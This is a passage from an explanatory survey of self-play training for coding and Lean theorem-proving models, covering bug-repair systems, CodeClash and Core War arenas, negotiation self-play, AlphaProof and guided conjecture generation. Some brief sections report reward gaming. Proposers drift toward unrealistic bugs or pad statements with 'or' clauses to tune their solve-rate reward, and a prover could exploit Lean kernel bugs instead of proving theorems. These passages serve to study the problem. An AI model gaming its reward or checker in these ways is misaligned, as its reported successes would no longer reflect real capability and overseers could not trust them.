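| Solver only | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
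| Ordinary self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

At the chosen checkpoint, the model trained with ordinary self-play still did better than the original model on human-made bugs. Stopping training in time therefore preserves the early gains, but a developer needs a set of realistic bugs to know when to stop.

In a separate comparison in the same paper, ordinary self-play averaged only 20.9% and scored 31.7% on human bugs, far worse than before training. Choi and colleagues don't explain why this average differs from the 29.1% in their main results. If the two averages come from separate runs of the same method, ordinary self-play varies between runs by more than the anchored version's seven-point lead. Anchored self-play was steadier, averaging 35.5% in the same comparison. Ordinary self-play still averaged only 19.6% when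 the proposer and solver had separate weights.

### Anchoring the proposer and the solver

Anchored self-play adds a pool of 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources and made only from training tasks. In some training episodes, a reference bug replaces the proposer's bug, and only the solver learns from the result. The proposer also earns a bonus for bugs that resemble those in the pool.

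To calculate the bonus, an embedding model turns each edit into a list of numbers. The system compares the proposer's edit with the five most similar reference edits and scales the result to a similarity sim(b) between 0 and 1. The reward for a valid bug is

r(b) = r_base(b) + 0.2 · clip(sim(b) − B),

where r_base is the reward for difficulty, B is a running average of recent similarities, and "clip" limits the size of the bonus.

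Even a bonus this small can have a large effect, because training normalises rewards within each group of candidate bugs. Suppose all four candidates for a task produce mixed results and earn 1. The proposer learns nothing from equal rewards. If the bonus changes them to 1.02, 1, 1 and 0.98, the normalised values become about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Among bugs of equal difficulty, the proposer then learns to prefer the most realistic one, as far as the embedding model can measure realism.

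Anchoring raised the average fix rate from 29.1% to 36.1%, or about 36 more bugs fixed out of 508. About 27 of these were model errors, seven were human-edited programs, and only one or two were human bugs. Drift had lowered performance most on bugs of human origin, but the final gain over ordinary self-play came mainly from fixing models' own mistakes.

Neither part of the remedy achieved much alone. Mixing in reference bugs gave an average of 29.5%, and the similarity bonus gave 30.9%. Choi and colleagues think the two complement each other because the bonus improves the proposer's bugs while the reference bugs keep exposing the solver to realistic ones. That is plausible, but the results of ordinary self-play vary so much that single figures can't establish how strongly the two parts interact.

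The choice of reference bugs also determined which results improved. A pool of human bugs alone gave the best result on human bugs, 67.5%, but only 11.8% and 11.0% on the two sets of model errors. A pool of model errors alone gave 65.4% on human bugs and 13.4% and 17.3% on model errors. Averaged over the four sources, the human-bug pool scored 32.0% and the model-error pool 34.4% (the paper's overall column swaps these figures). Using as few as 50 reference bugs gave better results than ordinary self-play, and larger pools improved results further, mostly on model errors.

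Limiting the proposer to a fixed list of small code changes did not work as a substitute for reference bugs. That version averaged about 23%, below the original model. Self-play SWE-RL restricts its proposer differently, partly by having it undo past fixes from a project's history.

### Measuring drift

Fix rates on outside bugs measure drift most directly, but they require a benchmark. Researchers can also measure the generated tasks themselves. Under anchoring, the proposer's bugs became more similar to the reference bugs, which is unsurprising because the reward used the same similarity measure. A more informative test compared the ordinary and anchored solvers on tasks where their proposers' bugs were about equally similar to the reference bugs. The anchored solver still fixed more, so its advantage did not come only from training on more realistic bugs.

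Simple statistics can hide a loss of variety in generated questions. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked the variety of word pairs in questions written by R-Zero, which trains on majority answers. Variety fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then recovered. But the questions had also become far longer, and longer texts naturally contain more different word pairs, so the recovery did not show that the questions had become more varied again.

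Choi and colleagues' experiments all use single Python functions, which the solver rewrites in full. The solver doesn't have to find the faulty file, manage dependencies, deal with a build system or use tools over a long session. Wei and colleagues point out that real projects involve months of work and thousands of interdependent decisions, and that unit tests can't fully validate them. A design mistake in such a project may not resemble any small edit in a reference pool.

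### Steering repair tasks in real repositories

Socratic-SWE, from June 2026, applies a similar idea to whole repositories, but chooses bugs for their usefulness to the solver more than for their resemblance to human ones. In the system that Xiao and colleagues built, each round has four steps:

1. A language model reads records of the solver's past attempts and writes short guides, called skills, that describe its recurring failures and successful methods.
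2. The proposer picks a skill and plants a bug that targets the weakness it describes.
3. Automatic checks confirm that the bug breaks the tests, that a repair exists and that repeated runs agree.
4. The proposer earns more if training on the bug would change the solver in the same direction as training on 100 trusted outside tasks.

According to the skill for OAuthLib, a library that handles login permissions, the solver confuses pieces of text with different meanings, such as a timestamp and a one-time code. The skill suggests bugs that swap them.

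Without the skills, the system reached 46.2% on SWE-bench Verified after three rounds, compared with 50.4% with them, so the outside tasks alone don't explain the result. The model's own failures were at least as important a guide. An adapted version of Absolute Zero, which let the model propose repair tasks freely, peaked at 45.0% in the second round and then fell to 44.4%.

SWE-growth, from November 2026, uses a second model, the teacher, to decide which bugs are worth learning from. When the solver failed all four attempts at a bug but the teacher succeeded at least twice, Liang and colleagues trained the solver on the teacher's repairs. The solver then tried again, and they used the bugs it fixed on only some attempts for reinforcement learning if the teacher did better on them. The proposer earned a reward for any bug that proved useful in either stage.

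On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks unlike those it trained on, the solver's score rose from 11.0% to 17.2%. With the teacher but without this selection, it scored 14.7% on Terminal-Bench, and 29.9% instead of 31.7% on SWE-Bench Pro.

The teacher does not have to be better than the solver overall. One weak teacher solved 192 of 688 test issues, fewer than the 195 the solver managed before training, but training with that teacher raised the solver's total to 208. A stronger teacher, which scored 51.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, produced a slightly worse solver than the usual teacher, which scored 38.5%.

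| System | Main outside guide | Benchmark | Before | Unsteered self-play | Steered self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored self-play | 900 reference bugs | BugSourceBench | 25.8% | 29.1% | 36.1% |
| Socratic-SWE | 100 trusted tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% | 47.0% | 50.4% |
| SWE-growth | A teacher model | SWE-Bench Pro | 27.7% | 29.1% | 31.7% |

The gains in different rows aren't comparable, because the models and benchmarks differ. SWE-growth is also a special case, since its unsteered version started from the same 101 issues. SWE-growth's advantage over that version came from the teacher model, which brings in whatever it learned from its own training data.

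### How much human data is enough?

These results could mean that human data still limits progress. The choice of reference bugs determined which repairs improved, and both repository systems plateaued while working from a fixed stock of outside material. Alternatively, they could mean that a little human data can direct a great deal of self-play, so the limit matters much less than it does in ordinary training.

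The reference bugs provide good evidence for the second reading, because they helped much more as a guide to self-play than as exercises. The solver-only version in Choi and colleagues' main table was trained to fix the same 900 reference bugs and averaged 27.9%, against 36.1% with anchored self-play. Training a model directly on correct solutions to reference bugs reduced its fix rate on human bugs from 58.3% to 46.5%. Socratic-SWE also needed few trusted tasks, scoring 49.2% with 20 of them and 50.6% with 200.

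*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with contest problems. They collected 146 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to solve. The proposer wrote an easier version of one of these, then a harder version of the easier problem, without seeing the original again. For example, a problem about moving through a grid of magnets led to one about finding the largest open area in a maze. With 20 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 33.7% of a separate test set, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 33.1% for a model trained directly on 601 human-written problems. It also solved 11 of the 146 hard problems at least once across three runs, though it often failed on the same problem at the next checkpoint.

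Even a small share of a human dataset can contain thousands of examples. Yu and colleagues guided self-play in mathematics and general reasoning with 5% of a human dataset, or about 11,600 questions. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7%, slightly above the 56.0% of a model trained on the full dataset. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained on the full dataset was still clearly better, averaging 54.3% against 50.7%.

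Human examples may not be the only way to keep a self-play loop stable. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, using pairs of answers in which one is assumed to be better because of how the model produced them. The system uses no human data and kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with declined after two. But steady improvement doesn't guarantee that a proposer's bugs will resemble those in real software.

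The second reading fits better over the range these experiments cover, because more outside material did not bring proportionate gains. When SWE-growth used 1,000 starting issues instead of 101, its score rose slightly on SWE-Bench Pro but fell from 17.5% to 16.1% on Terminal-Bench.

However, all the reference sets were fixed. Jana and colleagues leave open what should happen once a model can solve its target problems, and a pool of bugs will go out of date as languages and libraries change. Self-play on software may therefore need only a few human examples at a time, but it would need new ones for as long as people keep changing what they want from programs.

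## CodeClash and Core War, where programs compete

The kind of programming closest to Go is writing programs that compete against each other. A poker program, for example, has to beat other poker programs, so its task gets harder whenever they improve, without anyone writing new exercises or collecting more bugs. A `median` function has no opponent, so once a model can write one reliably, somebody has to find it a harder exercise.

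### Six arenas

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, tested language models on programming of this kind. The models don't play the games themselves. They write programs that play, and revise them between rounds. There are six games, or arenas:

- **BattleSnake:** snakes try to outlast each other on a grid.
- **Core War:** two programs try to crash each other in a shared memory.
- **Halite:** players compete for territory on a map.
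- **Poker:** the game is no-limit Texas hold'em.
- **RoboCode:** tanks fight a duel.
- **RobotRumble:** teams of robots fight on a grid.

A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, both models get up to 30 turns at a command line to edit their code. The arena then runs the two programs against each other, usually 1,000 times, and the program with the better score wins the round. Each model receives the logs of these games but can't see its opponent's code. Its only memory of earlier rounds is what it wrote into its own files.

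Eight models played ten tournaments against each rival in each arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an Elo rating of 1,389, just ahead of GPT-5 at 1,360 and o3 at 1,343. The order varied by arena, and Sonnet 4.5 came fourth at poker. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the ratings are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Programs written by people

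Yang and colleagues report that top models "lose every round against expert human programmers". Their evidence is that Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one expert's program. The results of a second experiment in the same paper were less one-sided. The researchers collected 264 human-written programs for Core War and 58 for RobotRumble, and ranked each set from weakest to strongest. A model started with the code of the weakest program and worked up the ranking, playing seven rounds against each opponent and revising its code as it went. It advanced to the next opponent if it won enough of the seven rounds, including the last.

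| Model | Core War rating against models | Human programs beaten, of 264 | RobotRumble rating against models | Human programs beaten, of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,641 | 205 | 1,423 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1,199 | 201 | 1,293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,043 | 233 | 1,044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1,092 | 57 |

No model reached the top of either ladder, but GPT-5 mini beat about 98% of the human programs on both. It climbed the highest even though it had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models. Yang and colleagues describe the two kinds of ranking as broadly consistent, but for these four models they are closer to opposites.

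Part of the reason may be that a climb ends at the first program a model can't beat, so one opponent it struggles against can determine its score. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro different editing tools, each stopped at exactly the same place in Core War as before. Another reason may be that the human programs never change, while a rival model revises its code every round. Whatever the explanation, success against one set of opponents poorly predicted success against another.

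### Fifteen rounds of revision

Models made most of their large changes early. In later rounds they mostly adjusted parameters and fixed small faults, or didn't change the playing program at all. They also learned less from the logs than they could have. In more than 65% of rounds, each model except the two Claude Sonnet models made changes that nothing it had read or tested could justify. Only Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in most rounds.

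Yang and colleagues also conclude that models adapt badly after a defeat. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because differences in opponents' strength could produce the same gap. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds against seven of its ten opponents and 10% against the other three, and these rates never change. It wins about 70% of rounds overall but only about 20% after a loss, because most of its losses are to the three strong opponents. The same pattern would appear if the model and its opponents kept improving equally fast.

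The codebases became steadily messier, whereas people usually settle on a structure and then refine it. Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files in an average tournament and never used 18 of them again after the round in which it wrote them. In one BattleSnake tournament it left 13 files with names starting with "analyze_", most of which did the same job. o3 created fewer than five files per tournament and came third, so tidiness seems to have mattered little to the results. The arenas score only the games, so models aren't penalized for code that is hard to maintain.

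### How Core War works

Core War dates from 1984. Its players write short programs, called warriors, in an assembly language made for the game. The simulated machine has a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. It loads the warriors at random positions, and they take turns executing one instruction at a time. A warrior can start extra processes, and it dies when it has none left. The instruction `dat` kills any process that tries to execute it, so the basic attack is to write a `dat` into a cell that the opponent is about to execute.

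One of the simplest warriors, which Yang and colleagues use as an example, is called Dwarf and fills four cells:

1. Add 4 to the number stored in cell 4.
2. Copy cell 4 forward by that number of cells.
3. Go back to cell 1.
4. A `dat`, stored with a number that starts at 0.

Dwarf therefore bombs the cell 4 places beyond its own `dat`, then the one 8 places beyond, and so on. After 2,000 passes, or 6,000 instructions, it has gone all the way round the memory. The last bomb lands harmlessly on the original `dat`, and the bombs miss Dwarf's other instructions. An opponent of four or more instructions that stays put will have a bomb in its code.

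Other warriors copy themselves around the memory faster than an opponent can destroy them, or search for the opponent before attacking. Since programs and data share the same cells, a warrior can rewrite its opponent's code or its own.

### Evolving against earlier champions

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used Core War to study what happens when programs have to keep up with one another. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. The researchers, from MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI, start with one warrior, w₀. In round t they search for

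w_t = arg max over w of E[ Fitness(w; {w₀, …, w_{t−1}}) ],

the warrior that does best on average in battles containing all the earlier champions. Surviving warriors share a fixed reward at each step of a battle. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, the survivor finishes with 1.5 points and the loser with 0.5.

In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes warriors and suggests changes to them. The search groups warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one in each group. Keeping only the best warrior overall made the results worse.

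The researchers first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors defeated 89.1% of the human ones, so the search could find a winning program for most opponents. But the average evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9% of them, since most had evolved to beat one opponent rather than to play Core War well.

The researchers ran the full process from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that the champions had not trained against. On average, champions from later rounds defeated or tied with more of these opponents. One champion, which the researchers picked out as a strong example, defeated or tied with 84.5% of them. When each new warrior faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, the number of three-way cycles, where three warriors beat one another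 as in rock-paper-scissors, fell by 77%.

Change slowed as the rounds went on. The method itself causes some of this slowing, because the newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth, so each addition alters the task less. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as different, and the method doesn't obviously explain this convergence. It was weak and visible only across many runs. According to the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

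Core War can in principle run any computation, and Kumar and colleagues think this leaves room for an open-ended arms race. But a real contest has a fixed memory and a time limit, so the number of possible warriors is finite. As in Go, there is a limit to how well anyone can play, even if the best strategy is a random mixture of warriors.

### From testing models to training them

Neither CodeClash nor Digital Red Queen makes a model better at programming. CodeClash evaluates models, and Digital Red Queen evolves programs without changing GPT-4.1 mini's weights. Yang and colleagues suggest training models in CodeClash's arenas, because a model learns nothing more from a unit test once it passes, whereas opponents that keep improving offer "a perpetual learning signal that doesn't saturate". That is plausible if the opponents stay close in strength and keep finding new ways to win. As in Go,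 measuring progress would still require outside opponents.

Opponents can make ordinary repair tasks harder too. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), 11 coding agents set defects for one another to repair over 1,500 turns. Within one family of models, a fixed solver failed far more often on tasks from the newest version than on tasks from older versions. This is early evidence that tasks get harder as the model writing them improves, as happens in Go. However, GPT-5.5 repaired 98.3% of the defects it reviewed, so few of them would have been useful for training it. The tournament also tested finished models rather than training them. A proposer trained to win it might drift towards bugs nobody makes, as in Self-play SWE-RL's proposer–solver game.

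Researchers have begun to use arenas for training. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) uses records of the original CodeClash tournaments. Recorded opponents can't respond to the learner, so they don't get harder to beat as it improves. Game-playing programs may also be a difficult place to start. *AutoHarness* (2026) had a model write complete game-playing programs, but only for 16 one-player games, because a two-player program has to reason about its opponent's strategy and often needs to search during play.

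Any such training would need a test on ordinary programming, since a model could master Core War without getting better at maintaining payroll software. Xiao and colleagues' competitive version of bug repair is closer to everyday work than any of these arenas, and it produced only a small gain.

### The same game with three goals

An experiment on negotiation shows more directly how the goal of a game affects what self-play teaches. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had two copies of GPT-3.5 divide a few books, hats and balls. Each copy was told only how much the items were worth to itself. After a conversation, each privately listed the items it would take. If the two lists didn't add up to exactly the items available, both scored zero.

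If X is the value of what one player receives and Y the value of what the other receives, the first player's reward is

R = X + λY.

With λ = 1 the players share a goal, with λ = 0 each is rewarded only for its own items, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum. The researchers played 500 games per round, fine-tuned the model on the conversations with above-average rewards, and repeated this for up to ten rounds.

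| Goal | Average score with a copy of itself | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Mixed (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Competitive (λ = −1) | always 0 | not fully tested |

The highest possible average scores in self-play were 15 for the cooperative game and 7.5 for the mixed one. In the competitive game, one player's gain cancels the other's loss, so Liao and colleagues tested the model trained on it against GPT-4 instead of itself and found no improvement. In preliminary games with people, this model failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time.

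The competitive model had learned to write down its opponent's share instead of its own, which worked perfectly between copies of the model but almost never with anyone else. Suppose the players agree that A takes three books and B takes two hats and a ball. If each writes the other's share, A lists two hats and a ball, B lists three books, and the lists still add up. If only A does this, both players claim the hats and the ball, and the deal fails.

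The zero-sum version gave the model little to learn, so it would be too strong to conclude from it that models learn poorly from competition. A player could guarantee a score of 0 by refusing every deal, and any deal that helped one side hurt the other equally, so two well-informed players had no reason to agree on anything. Useful examples were also scarce because the untrained model rarely completed a valid deal, and the researchers had to add games in which both players scored zero.

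In the other two versions, the model mostly improved at the basics. Copies of the model reached agreement in more than 90% of games, up from 6.8%, as it stopped inventing items and breaking the rules. In mixed games with people, scores did not rise over the rounds when the researchers excluded failed negotiations. Self-play made the model reliable at completing deals but did little to improve the deals it got. A stronger model than GPT-3.5 would start with fewer such mistakes and might gain less.

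Even so, the experiment shows that self-play can help when there is no opponent to defeat. In zero-sum games, playing at equilibrium guarantees only that a player won't lose on average, which doesn't help a player who wants to reach a deal.

### How much software has an opponent?

Some valuable software faces people who adapt to it, including trading systems, spam filters, fraud detection and defences against hackers. An opponent that keeps improving is therefore a realistic source of difficulty for this kind of work. Kumar and colleagues suggest using methods like theirs to attack systems before they are released.

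Defeating an opponent is only part of what a useful program has to do. A spam filter that blocks every message defeats every spammer, but nobody would use it because it also blocks legitimate mail. Someone has to specify which messages should get through, and competing against better spammers doesn't provide that information.

Most programs have no adversary. Yang and colleagues argue that real software competes in a broader sense, because developers try to keep users and increase revenue. But customers judge that competition, and the arenas don't include their needs. The competition also isn't zero-sum, since two companies can both sell good payroll software. Winning only requires beating the other programs, but a payroll department needs the right answer. Two payroll programs could compete on speed for years, both getting faster, and still deduct the wrong tax.

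## Theorem proving in Lean

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, lets a computer check every step of a proof. A proof is either valid or not, so theorem proving has as exact a measure of success as Go, but with no opponent to beat or customers to satisfy. If self-play on code stalls mainly because tests miss mistakes, self-play in Lean should keep improving.

### How Lean checks a proof

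A formal proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, is one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Here is a very short one:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The other lines are tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller goals, Q and P, and each `exact` line proves one of them using half of the assumption `h`. Lean turns the tactics into a complete record of the argument, which a small program called the kernel checks.

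Lean's kernel accepts a wrong proof only if the kernel itself has a bug, whereas a wrong program can pass all three tests for `median`. Kernel bugs do exist, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. A prover in training might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked. Lean now comes with several extra kernels for rechecking proofs. Claude wrote one of them under Breitner's supervision, along with a machine-checked proof that this kernel cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent.

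No kernel checks whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives this example:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in the natural numbers for n > 2 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a statement's assumptions accidentally contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean's kernel will accept a short proof of it.

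### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest successor to AlphaZero in this field. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat proving as a one-player game. The position is the current assumptions and remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts. The proof of `swap` uses three tactics but scores −2, because only `constructor` and one `exact` count. This scoring encourages the program to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

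A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. It first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The search uses nearly the same formula as AlphaZero's, with a few changes:

- A tactic is a piece of text, so there is no complete list of legal moves. The network proposes a sample, and the search requests more at positions it visits often.
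- If V is minus the estimated number of steps left, the search uses Q = γ^(−V−1), where γ is slightly below 1. A tactic that completes the proof has V = −1 and Q = 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic with V = −5 would have Q ≈ 0.66.
- When a goal splits, every part needs a proof. The search then replaces Q with 1 − Q, which directs it to the part that looks hardest.
- The search never has to commit to a move. A Go player can't take a stone back, but a prover can return to any earlier position.

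#### Where the problems came from

Every game of Go starts from an empty board, but Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics has no single starting position from which self-play could reach everything else. AlphaProof therefore needed a large collection of statements. They had a version of Gemini translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in several ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements.

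The translations were often wrong: on 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator succeeded 60% of the time with one attempt. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it and learn from success at either. Because Lean checks proofs exactly, a model practising on a mistranslated statement still learns correct mathematics, whereas practising with a wrong test for `median` teaches it to write wrong programs.

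A scheduler kept the difficulty suitable. It favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof had solved on only some recent attempts, and it allowed more search after failures. However, it could only choose from the existing collection, so the main training is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning on collected tasks than to self-play.

That training took about 80,000 TPU-days, and producing the translations took about 100,000. AlphaZero could get its practice games from the rules of chess with almost no extra effort, but supplying AlphaProof with problems took more compute than training on them. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of the collection.

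#### Training during the attempt

AlphaProof can also continue training while it works on a hard problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands for each problem. A copy of the network trains on them until it proves the original. Here an AI system sets the tasks, though Gemini doesn't learn from how useful they turn out to be.

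The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads, leaving out geometry, and from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

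On the Olympiad problems, each tenfold increase in computing raised AlphaProof's score by four or five percentage points. The score was still rising at the end, but at that rate another ten points would take roughly 100 times as much computing. AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the problems in number theory and algebra, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

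This was the first medal-level result by an AI system, but the conditions differed from those for human contestants. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. It eliminated at least 98% of them on two problems but only 7% on the hardest.

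### The Self-play Theorem Prover

A prover eventually stops learning from a fixed collection of problems, even with a perfect checker. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) gives an example from an experiment with Isabelle, another proof checker. After proving 11.4% of a collection of problems, the model generated 2.5 million attempted proofs for the rest. Only 131 were correct, and the model could learn nothing from the others.

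Dong and Ma wanted an algorithm that could "run and self-improve indefinitely without more data". In their Self-play Theorem Prover, one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer receives a theorem that the model has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result used in the proof). It writes a related conjecture, and the solver makes 32 attempts to prove it.

The proposer then trains on its own best conjectures. The system selects them as follows:

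1. The solver must succeed at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, so between one and eight of the 32.
2. A successful proof must use the lemma, which keeps the conjecture connected to the original theorem.
3. The system discards the 20% of conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements. This discourages long, complicated statements that have simple proofs.
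4. It gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved problems in the collection, so that the proposer doesn't concentrate on a single topic.

In one case, the proposer started from the theorem 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 and wrote a harder statement with a similar proof, (1 + x)^(2n) ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. Another conjecture was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. This is true, but the remainder is always 0, so a textbook would probably not include it.

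Over 48 rounds, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. It proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of translated problems. The previous best was 13.2%, from a system that trained repeatedly on its own correct proofs but did not write conjectures.

The improvement carried over to other problems. On miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems, a version trained only on LeanWorkbook and its own conjectures solved 61.1% with 3,200 attempts per problem. The same base model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 54.9%.

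Some statements in LeanWorkbook cannot be proved because of errors in the problems or their translations. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the statements their model had failed to prove and found that 13 were unprovable. The model had proved 28.5% of the collection. If the sample is typical, about 54% is provable (28.5% + 0.35 × 71.5%), and the model had already proved about half of that. The sample is small, and Dong and Ma put the maximum provable share between 38.7% and 68.5%. A prover's success rate may therefore level off because few provable statements remain.

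### Adding a guide

Bailey, Wen and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, ran self-play for longer in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) to see where progress would stop. They started with the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open-weight model trained for Lean, and 3,323 target problems. They had removed problems that other provers solved easily, that a prover could disprove by proving the negation, or that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable.

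In each round the solver makes eight attempts at every target. For each target it has never solved, the proposer writes one simpler, related problem, and the solver makes eight attempts at that too. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores the proposer's problem. The proposer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is 1 − s, except that it is zero if the solver always fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the round. The guide's score is

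R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance to the target ranges from 0 to 5, and redundancy is 1 if the problem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. Complexity ranges from 0 to 4, and any problem rated 3 or 4 receives an overall score of zero.

Suppose the target is an inequality about the sides of a triangle. The proposer might add the assumption that the sides are in order of length, which is a sensible first case. If the solver succeeds twice in eight attempts and the guide gives relevance 4 with no complexity or redundancy, the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. If the proposer instead joins four unrelated claims with "or" and the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the problem would earn more than the first on solve rate alone (0.875 against 0.75), but the guide reduces its reward to zero.

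Bailey and colleagues found that this kind of problem became common when they removed the guide. After about 4 million generations, the proposer increasingly wrote long conclusions made of claims joined by "or". These eventually made up more than 80% of its problems, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and conclusions were nearly ten times as long. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so the proposer can probably adjust the difficulty by hiding an easy claim among hard ones. This resembles the tunnel vision that Wei and colleagues described for code. Lean checked every proof correctly, and the version without the guide produced more solvable problems than the full system, but the extra practice did not help with the targets.

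### How much each part helped

Bailey and colleagues attribute the plateaus in earlier self-play systems to this drift. They have strong evidence that the drift happens, but it did less harm than the strange problems might suggest. They estimated that the full system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the guide. Estimates of this kind varied by about 1.1 points when they refitted the curve on random halves of the data. The guided version was ahead throughout training, so the guide probably does help, but the benefit is small.

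Showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the target and the guide, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The proposer still wrote problems of suitable difficulty, but practising on them did not help the solver solve more targets.

They also tried showing the targets to a proposer they didn't train, much as AlphaProof used a fixed Gemini model. This beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than both versions with a trained proposer. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the fixed proposer wrote, so it had less and less to practise on. Training the proposer had made little difference in Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL, possibly because those runs were too short for the solver to master the kinds of problem an untrained proposer could write.

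The solver can also stall the loop. When it was trained with CISPO, a widely used type of reinforcement learning algorithm, its attempts at a problem soon became nearly identical, so they tended to succeed or fail together. Solve rates moved to 0 or 1, the proposer earned no rewards, and self-play brought no improvement.

### What the curves predict

To estimate the limit, Bailey and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

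R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of generations, used as a proxy for compute, and R_0 is the share solved at the start. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. As C grows, C_mid / C shrinks towards zero and R_C approaches A.

For the full system, A is 67.1%, which is 7% higher than for reinforcement learning alone. If the curve holds, about 1,090 of the 3,323 targets would remain unsolved however long training continued, and returns would diminish as the system approached that limit. If B were 1, the system would achieve 90% of its possible gain at 9 × C_mid and 99% at 99 × C_mid, so those nine extra percentage points would take ten times as much computing as all the earlier progress.

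Every curve of this form has a limit, so the fit can only estimate where a limit would be, not show that one exists. Some of the remaining targets may also be unprovable, since the filters could not catch every faulty translation. Even so, the curve for Bailey and colleagues' best system levels off with a third of the problems unsolved, although they begin with the idea that nothing in principle bounds what self-play can learn.

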